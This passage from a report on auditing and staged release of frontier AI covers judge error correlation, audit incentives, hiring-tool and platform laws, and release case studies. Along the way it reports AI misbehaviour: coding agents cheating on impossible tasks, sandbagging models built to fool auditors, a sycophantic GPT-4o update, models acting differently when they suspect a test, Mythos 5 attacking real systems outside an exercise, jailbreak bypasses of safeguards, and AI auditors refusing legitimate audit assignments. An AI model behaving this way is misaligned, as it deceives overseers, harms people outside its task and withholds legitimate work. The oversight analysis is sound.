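Choosing a judge from another company reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models that share a developer or a base architecture, and also between models that are individually accurate. Goel and colleagues likewise found, among 130 models, that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. The models best able to audit a frontier model may therefore also be the most likely to share its errors.

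Later work also supports the overlap, but measuring it is complicated because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) calculated that on one reasoning test, two wrong answers to the same question would match 81% of the time by chance. With this stricter baseline, models look less alike than on Goel's measure, although the ranking of pairs by similarity hardly changes.

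*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with a cheaper, specialized kind of AI judge. The language models repeated nearly all of the specialized judge's confident errors. An error was counted when a judge disagreed with human raters. The raters also disagreed among themselves, so they may be the source of some of the shared errors.

*AURA-Eval* (2026) found little evidence that AI judges favor models from their own developer. It used a panel of three AI judges to rate how safely agents behaved. For each of four models that shared a developer with one of the judges, the researchers replaced that judge with a DeepSeek model. The share of behavior rated safe changed by at most 2.0 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically detectable. But the other two judges stayed the same each time, which would dampen any effect. The test also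 would not detect an error shared by all the judges, including the replacement.

An audit's result can depend heavily on what the auditor is given. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test whether coding agents cheat on impossible tasks. A panel of three AI judges scored the cheating from 1 to 10. When the auditing model had records of the target's past behavior on a related benchmark, the average score in one pairing of auditor and target rose from 1.7 to 6.1. Across the pairings, most of the increase also appeared when the auditor got only the benchmark's one-paragraph abstract. Giving the auditor a real codebase to draw on lowered the score in another pairing from 4.8 to 1.3. The target models were the same throughout, so a company that wanted a low score could get one by choosing the setup, and outside readers need to know exactly what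 the auditor was given.

But auditors also want realistic material, because a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. Their score for how well test conversations pass for real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, while the rate of cheating didn't change significantly. Most of the tests were still easy to tell from real use, and an outsider would need such material from the company to make them more convincing.

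AI auditors can also refuse assignments. In Slater's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol rejected many of its assignments on harmful requests as possible cybersecurity risks. The researchers also replaced their first judge, Claude Sonnet 5, because it refused so often.

### Planted faults and natural ones

All of these detection rates are for faults that researchers planted, and researchers disagree about which way this biases the results. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted faults are easier to find. Their training changed only a small part of each model, and a fault that develops gradually throughout training may leave fainter and more scattered traces. Taylor and colleagues note that their planted faults could be harder to find, because a team built the sandbagging models specifically to defeat the auditors. They also warn that real sandbaggers might resist the retraining that worked well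 on the planted ones. The 58% from AuditBench is therefore not an upper or lower limit on the detection rate for audits of commercial models.

Auditors in these games also start with information that a real auditor lacks. An AuditBench agent knows that there is one planted behavior and that it should keep looking, while someone auditing a new commercial model doesn't know how many problems there are, if any. A game can also penalize an auditor for a correct finding. The Llama model had flaws before anyone planted anything, and an agent that reported one of those instead of the planted behavior would fail the run.

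There is some evidence that the tools work on faults that nobody planted. Anthropic used its agents on Claude Opus 4 before release, and they found such behaviors, including a tendency to drift into what the company called a "spiritual bliss" state, but nobody knows how many others they missed.

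## What happens when outside audits are paid for or required by law

The auditors in those experiments had no client to please, but a commercial auditor who reports a fault may lose the next contract. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from Indian factories, where researchers could send a second team to repeat the auditor's measurements.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to file a yearly environmental audit. The plant picks and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons to measure pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler exhaust. An audit firm can work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it can lose its certification for an inaccurate report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant,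 the most common type, cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried a different arrangement together with the state's pollution regulator. Their trial covered 473 plants over two years. They randomly put 233 of them in a treatment group and left the other 240 under the ordinary system. The treatment had four parts:

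1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever it reported.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The auditors knew the odds but not which visits the colleges would check.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

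Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked some of the ordinary plants without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for particles in the exhaust, but 59% of the re-check readings were above it. The auditors had also placed 73% of the plants in a narrow band just under the limit, but only 19% of the re-check readings fell there. Someone inventing a reading would have good reason to choose that band, because it is legal and doesn't look suspiciously good.

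Across all pollutants, ordinary auditors reported readings within the limit 29 percentage points more often than the re-checks did. The treatment cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since readings from the treated plants still clustered under the limit more than they should have.

Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time. They reported more pollution at the treated plants, which no longer chose and paid their auditors, than at the ordinary ones. Honest firms signing up for the new scheme therefore can't explain the improvement.

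The treated plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the ordinary plants (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). This estimate depends heavily on a few very dirty plants, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

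The dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power over 70% of the time when its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when they found less than one and a half times the limit.

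Every treated plant got the whole package of changes, so the trial can't show which of them caused the effect. There is some evidence that accuracy pay helped. Reported pollution at the treated plants had been drifting down during the first year, and it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, relative to the ordinary plants, when the accuracy pay began. But the auditors at all the treated plants switched to the new pay together, so this comparison isn't randomized, and something else may have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues also think the changes depend on each other. Without random assignment of auditors, a plant could still shop for a lenient one, and without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers.

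They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. They also caution that the results might fade over time, for example if the people doing the re-checks began to collude with the auditors.

An AI version of this reform would need a fund that developers pay into and a body that assigns evaluators. Assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because there are few frontier developers and an evaluator needs time to learn how each one works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated clients.

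Even then, the reform would make audits more honest but not complete. The engineering colleges measured the same pollutants in the same places as the auditors, so they could catch an auditor who lied but couldn't detect a pollutant that neither group measured.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. Its Local Law 144 covers automated tools that employers use to screen job applicants or choose whom to promote. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) says enforcement began on July 5, 2023. Employers that use such a tool must hire an independent auditor to test it every year. They must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

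The main number in these audits is the *impact ratio*, the rate at which the tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool advances 30% of white applicants and 21% of Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.7. Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to report the ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

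About five months after enforcement began, 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers for the study *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to job seekers from 13 (3%).

Nobody outside the other 373 employers can tell whether they broke the law by not posting an audit. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can use identical software and have different duties, depending on how their recruiters treat the score. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge that decision. An employer with no posted audit may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, or may have done an audit and withheld it. Wright and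 colleagues call this situation null compliance.

Withholding a bad audit may save an employer money. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a published audit with poor ratios could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. The employers with the worst results therefore have the most reason not to publish, so we can't judge from the published audits how biased hiring tools are in general.

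Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every published audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This figure is a share of audits, while the earlier survey's 96% above 0.8 is a share of ratios. Because an audit contains many ratios, low ratios can be rare overall and still appear in many audits. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, an audit with 20 ratios would have a 56% chance of containing at least one below 0.8.

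These numbers understate the problem with audit quality. The law allows auditors to use "test data" when there is too little data from real applicants, and 16% of the reports relied on it. Some auditors produced the scores with a random number generator. Random scores come out about equal for every group, so such an audit would give a good result even to a tool that rejected every woman who applied.

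Data from real applicants could be uninformative too. Auditors may pool records from several employers that use the same tool, even though one employer might advance the top half of candidates and another only the top tenth. An employer can therefore post an audit that contains little or none of its own hiring data. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it.

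Most audits also lacked the race or sex of some applicants. To see how much this matters, suppose a tool advanced 30 of 100 applicants known to be Hispanic, and 30% of the most-selected group. The impact ratio is 1. Now suppose there are 50 more applicants whose ethnicity nobody recorded. If all 50 were Hispanic and the tool rejected them all, the true selection rate would be 30/150, or 20%, and the ratio would be 0.67. In general, if *s* of *n* known applicants were selected and *x* applicants are unknown, the true rate lies between

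*s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

Using these bounds, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. They don't think every missing applicant came from one group, but even if the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, 28% of the ratios could still be below 0.8. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool on anything.

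All of these auditors were supposed to be independent, but independence was not enough. The law didn't ensure that they had the right data, and it let their clients decide whether an audit was needed.

### Who checks the checkers in New York

DCWP mostly waited for complaints, a poor strategy because applicants rarely know how a tool affected their application. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in 2025.

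That December, the New York State Comptroller reported on the agency's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached the agency.

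The Comptroller rechecked DCWP's work, much as the engineering colleges had rechecked the work of Gujarat's auditors. Without the Comptroller's review of the same documents, the city's result of one problem in 32 would have suggested that nearly everyone who posted an audit was obeying the law.

DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from November, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division at the agency, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. Law firms sell compliance advice, so they have some reason to overstate the risk, but the agency does seem better equipped than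 in 2023.

### Yearly audits of large platforms

The European Union requires broad audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) considers mandatory audits a viable option for generative AI too.

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires each of these companies to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor can't accept a fee that depends on the result, sell the company related services in the year before or after the audit, or do these audits for the same company for more than ten years in a row. These rules are sensible, but the auditor still hopes the company will hire it again. Auditors in Gujarat invented readings even though their limit was three years.

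The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, such as assessing the risks its service poses to children. It gives a conclusion on each duty and an overall opinion, which is negative if any one conclusion is negative. Several of the first reports, published in late 2024, were negative overall, but readers have to check the separate conclusions to see how many duties a company failed. Even a company that gets a good result for assessing a risk properly can still run a harmful service.

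Unlike New York's employers, European platforms must respond when an audit isn't fully positive. They have a month to set out how they will carry out the auditor's recommendations. If they reject one, they must explain why and describe what they will do instead.

### What frontier developers must do

A law can require a company to publish information, to let outsiders examine its systems, or to act on what they find. So far, laws on frontier AI mostly require companies to publish information.

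In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks. The Act doesn't explicitly require anyone to audit those tests, as Fortune noted in January 2026. Independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice for complying with the Act, which contains more specific commitments. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to bring in qualified outside evaluators for models that may pose "systemic risks", and to give outside evaluators free access. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched properly and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a lot while evaluators are scarce. The developer still chooses the evaluator, as the plants did in Gujarat.

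Since August 2, 2026, the EU AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. In these evaluations, the developer neither picks nor pays the examiner. But the Commission decides when to conduct them, so a model can reach the market without one.

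The Act requires a "conformity assessment" before high-risk AI systems are sold, but for most uses on its high-risk list, including credit scoring, Article 43 lets the provider carry out the assessment itself, which makes it a self-audit. Fortune overstated the role of outsiders when it reported that AI systems for high-risk uses, such as deciding on loans, need an external assessment.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest AI models hire an outside auditor every year, but the governor vetoed it. The law that followed in 2025, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently comply by saying that none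 were. Developers that make false statements or fail to follow their own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. The version the governor approved in December 2025 requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, starting on January 1, 2027. It also sets up an oversight office within the state's financial regulator but doesn't require outside audits.

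| Law | What the company must publish | Outside examination | Duty to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Summary of a bias audit | Yearly, by an auditor the employer hires | None under this law |
| EU, Digital Services Act | Audit report and the company's response | Yearly, by an auditor the platform hires | Follow the recommendations or justify not doing so |
| EU, AI Act with the Code of Practice | Summaries of safety documents, where needed | By evaluators the developer chooses, with exceptions; the Commission may also examine models | Reduce serious risks; the Commission can restrict sales |
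| California, SB 53 | Safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | None required | Follow its own framework |
| New York State, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Safety protocols | None required | Follow its own protocols |

The United States had no federal AI regulation when Fortune surveyed the field in January 2026. President Trump had signed an executive order aimed at states that pass their own AI laws. His administration argued that businesses would find a single national standard easier to follow, but it had not yet proposed one.

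Brundage told Fortune that demand for audits could also come from insurers, investors and corporate customers. Insurers are probably the most promising. In Gujarat, the plants paid for audits and benefited when the audits were wrong, whereas an insurer that covers an AI company loses money if an audit misses a costly fault. The insurer therefore has a reason to insist on a competent auditor and perhaps on re-checks. But an insurer cares about the losses its policy covers, and the worst harms from frontier AI could far exceed what any policy would pay.

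## Staged testing and release in practice

The law mostly lets frontier developers decide when a model is ready and how fast to release it. They usually release it in stages, so that a fault can be discovered while it affects few people.

### The cycle

A company first tests a new model internally. It then gives limited access to outsiders, such as evaluators, selected customers and red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses). If the results are good enough, it releases the model more widely, perhaps starting with a small random share of users, and monitors what happens. Finally it decides whether to continue, limit the model or withdraw it. A significant change to the model should start the cycle again.

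| Step | What it can reveal | Grounds for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | Dangerous abilities; kinds of misbehavior the company already knows about | A dangerous ability with no tested safeguard; doubts among expert testers that no test has settled |
| Limited outside access | Ways around the safeguards; faults the company's staff overlooked | A bypass that unlocks many harmful tasks; outside testers who are still making progress when their time runs out |
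| Wider release | Faults that appear only with many users, or unusual ones | A failure rate above a limit set beforehand; too few uses to measure the rate |
| Monitoring | Slow harms and new attacks | Serious harm; loss of the records needed to notice it |

The last column should include missing evidence because a stage with too few uses will probably miss a rare fault. Before the stage begins, the company should also write down what would make it stop, because once it has a launch date and some encouraging numbers, it will be tempted to explain away a bad sign.

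### Drug trials as a comparison

Medicine has the best-measured version of this cycle. A phase 1 trial usually gives a new drug to a few dozen people, mainly to check its safety. Phase 2 tests whether it seems to work in a larger group of patients, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands more. By the trade group BIO's count for 2011 to 2020, 52% of candidates went on from phase 1 to phase 2, 29% from phase 2 to phase 3, and 58% from phase 3 to an application for approval. US regulators approved 91% of the applications. Together, these rates mean about 8% of the drugs that entered phase 1 reached the market. Many of the others didn't work, so the rates don't show how many dangerous drugs each phase stopped.

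Even drugs that pass often turn out to have unknown risks. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of treatments for acute injuries, cites a 2017 study by Downing and colleagues, which found that about a third of the new drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 later needed a significant safety action. The most common action was a boxed warning, the strongest kind on a US drug label.

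Such figures depend heavily on what counts as a safety action. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* followed 52 cancer drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved early, on preliminary evidence, between 2011 and 2020. Of these, 36 (69%) had a later safety action, and the first typically came about two years after approval. But most actions were ordinary additions to the warnings on the label. At most 12 of the drugs (23%) had a boxed warning, a public safety notice or a withdrawal for safety reasons.

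The rule of three explains why trials miss rare reactions. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, it could still affect one patient in 1,000, or 1,000 people out of a million. The FDA expects this and often requires more research after approval. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* found that 97 of the 110 new drugs the FDA approved from 2009 to 2012 came with at least one required follow-up study. An AI regulator could attach the same kind of condition to a release.

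Other parts of the drug system are harder to copy. A tablet keeps the same active ingredient for decades, while GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, had five major updates in its first year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Evidence from testing one version therefore goes out of date quickly.

AI companies use control groups when they run A/B tests, giving a new model to a random sample of users and comparing them with everyone else. But these tests mostly measure what is easy to record, such as ratings and usage, whereas a drug trial has to track each patient's health. They also miss harm to people in neither group, such as the victims of a cyberattack that a user planned with the model's help.

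The biggest difference is that a drug company can't sell a new drug until the regulator approves it, while an AI developer can normally release a model unless somebody stops it.

### GPT-2, released by size

OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-2 in 2019 is an early example of staging. The company worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. It published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, in February. A version with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the purpose as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. Over those nine months, OpenAI studied the risks itself and with outside partners.

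OpenAI's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), gives "minimal evidence of misuse so far" as one reason for publishing the two largest versions. It also cites the model's beneficial uses and what OpenAI had learned from its partners.

The evidence about misuse was weak, though, because people ran GPT-2 on their own computers, where OpenAI couldn't watch them. Each stage also brought a more capable model, so a lack of misuse at one stage was a poor guide to the next. If people had misused a version, OpenAI could have held back the larger ones, but it couldn't have recalled copies already downloaded.

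A company that keeps a model on its own servers can withdraw it, as long as nobody copies the weights. In 2022, Stability AI planned to start by keeping its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### GPT-4o and the flattering update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering them, it reinforced their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

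OpenAI's automated tests of the update's abilities and behavior generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. But none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no launch test measured it, although people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk for a while. The company had to weigh a few people's impressions against the good test results. It released the update because users had liked the model, and later said this was "the wrong call".

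A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped. People often enjoy flattery, so a test that counts approval can give a sycophantic model a higher score. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, and it believes this helped weaken the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The A/B test looked at the same kind of ratings, so OpenAI was checking the model partly against a measure it had just trained the model to satisfy. The test was therefore likely to miss the same fault as the training rewards.

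An outside reviewer who saw only the scores would have had little reason to object either. The best warning came from the expert testers, so the reviewer would have needed to talk to them.

OpenAI withdrew the update quickly because the model ran on its own servers. The company monitored the update over the weekend and concluded by Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy, to consider an extra trial phase with volunteers, and to let behavior problems block a launch even when the quantitative results are good. Under these rules OpenAI still makes the decision alone, but its testers' doubts should count for more.

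### Claude Mythos, from 50 partners to the public

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The aim was to let them repair their code before attackers had similar models.

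After a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found there as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 91% were real flaws but only 62% were high or critical, so the model's own severity ratings were often too high.

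Repairs were much slower. By May 22, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the about 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. It was still early in the 90 days that maintainers usually get before a flaw becomes public, but some were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to slow down.

This stage gave defenders a head start. It couldn't show much about misuse, because the partners were vetted organizations searching mostly their own code and had little in common with the people who would use a public version. Anthropic had also chosen the partners itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral "staged release board" pick who gets early access. That could bring in a wider range of uses, and auditors would have less reason to fear losing access after an unflattering report.

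Anthropic said a general release would depend on better safeguards. On May 22, it wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent such a model from causing severe harm. On June 2, it admitted about 150 more organizations from over 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published that day, that it had "yet to develop" the necessary safeguards.

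One week later, Anthropic released a model of this class to everyone as Claude Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the release came less than three months after the company had called existing safeguards insufficient. The company worked on the safeguards throughout that time, so the decision wasn't necessarily hasty. But its launch announcement gives no numerical threshold that the safeguards had to meet and doesn't identify the result that changed the company's mind between June 2 and June 9.

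The main addition was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When they flag a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days to help it investigate attacks. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the same model without the safeguards against hacking.

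Outsiders tested the classifiers before the launch. In more than 1,000 hours, participants in a bug bounty program found no universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior. But Anthropic disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had "made progress towards one" in a brief testing window. That was a reason to give the institute more time before the launch, because if testers are still making progress when their time runs out, the company hasn't learned how long the safeguards would hold.

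### An unplanned withdrawal

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

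Anthropic objected that weaker public models could do the same. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process grounded in technical facts. It argued that recalling models over such narrow bypasses would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this view, but the bypass seems to have been minor. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

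The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day with an additional classifier. The classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless programming requests more often. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

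The company and the government had no agreed way to decide how severe a jailbreak must be before a model has to be taken offline. Anthropic has since started drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily an attacker could use it, and how easily someone could find it. The scale could supply the grounds for withdrawal that were missing in June, but so far the companies that would have to withdraw their models are the ones writing it.

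### Models that recognize a test

Every stage before real use depends on the model behaving in tests as it would elsewhere, an assumption that is getting weaker. In AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). OpenAI also reports that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026).

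Auditors need to know how often a model acts on the possibility that it is being tested, not just how often it considers it. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 (the safety report published with the model) gives a figure closer to this. Investigators used white-box tools to look for signs of test awareness in transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means the awareness was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

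These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which criticizes the card for offering little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior. The criticism is fair, because awareness could have made the model more careful or more reckless, and readers can't correct the card's other results without knowing the direction and size of the effect.

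A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate *f* when it doesn't suspect a test and never misbehaves when it does. If it suspects a test in a fraction *a* of test cases, chosen independently of how tempting the case is, the measured rate is

*f*(1 − *a*).

If *a* is 43%, the model would misbehave about 1.75 times as often in real use, when it doesn't suspect a test, as it does in the tests. At 96%, it would misbehave 25 times as often. Clean results would also be weaker evidence, because at 96% only 400 of 10,000 clean tests would count, raising the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.03% to 0.75%.

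That is close to a worst case. The real effect may be smaller, since Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in cheating when they made tests more realistic, though most of those tests were still easy to recognize.

Suspicion can also make behavior worse. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. Before release, Anthropic's automated assessment had rated the model's misaligned behavior as low.

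Mythos 5 had often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that misunderstanding doesn't explain all of the attacks. In replications of the exercise, the model gave invalid reasons for believing that the people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

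### Harm before release

A cycle tied to release also starts too late for some risks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. An outside partner had built the tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. One case, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

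Anthropic's initial self-audit, a search of about 141,000 transcripts, missed that case but found the other three. The company came across the missing transcripts while preparing material to share with METR, an outside evaluator. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Companies also use new models internally before outsiders can. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before employees could use the model widely as an agent, but long tasks on a network are hard to test in a day. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behavior appeared only after the review, in monitored internal use.

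Some of this internal work affects the tests themselves. *Evaluation Awareness*, an IAPS policy brief, reports that Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex both helped debug the tools their developers used to evaluate them, and warns that a misaligned model could sabotage such tools. Outside evaluators have begun to review models in internal use, but a company could also extend its own testing and release cycle to these models by treating each new internal permission as a release, with tests beforehand and grounds for revoking it.

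## Outside evaluators at frontier AI companies

When an outside evaluator finds a fault in a frontier model, the company decides what to do about it. Stephen Casper, the lead author of the 2024 paper on black-box access, and three coauthors tried to measure how often companies act on such findings. Their results appeared in November 2026 as the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (The Belfer Center is a research center at Harvard.)

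### What companies do with the findings

The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. These contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, which the researchers narrowed down:

| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that may be a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
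| Findings that met preset criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings without a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86.0%) |

Both filters make the result harder to dismiss. Because the researchers judged hazards by developers' published frameworks, a company can't easily reply that nobody in the industry takes the danger seriously. They also set the criteria for significant risk beforehand, since otherwise they might have been tempted to call a finding significant because a company had ignored it.

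A company's action counted as a response only if it was a specific step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and the company publicly documented the step and credited the finding. Of the 179 findings, 25 (14%) had such a response.

Suppose an evaluator reports that a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent if asked in Welsh. The company counts as having responded if it adds a filter for Welsh and credits the evaluator. If it adds the same filter but mentions only "improved safeguards" in its release notes, it counts as not having responded, just like a company that did nothing.

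So the 86% is the share of findings without a response that outsiders can trace, and the share that companies ignored may be much lower. If a fraction *u* of the 154 findings led to a fix that the company never linked to the finding in public, the share that led to a fix is

(25 + 154*u*)/179.

This is 14% if *u* is zero, 57% if *u* is one half, and 100% if *u* is one. Public documents alone can't show which figure is closest.

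Silent fixes probably don't explain all 154 cases, because a company that has fixed a serious fault usually wants customers and regulators to know. Brundage and colleagues cite problems that developers fixed after government institutes found them. Companies do have reasons to fix faults quietly. A description of a new safeguard may help attackers get around it, and a company that credits an outsider admits that its own tests missed the fault.

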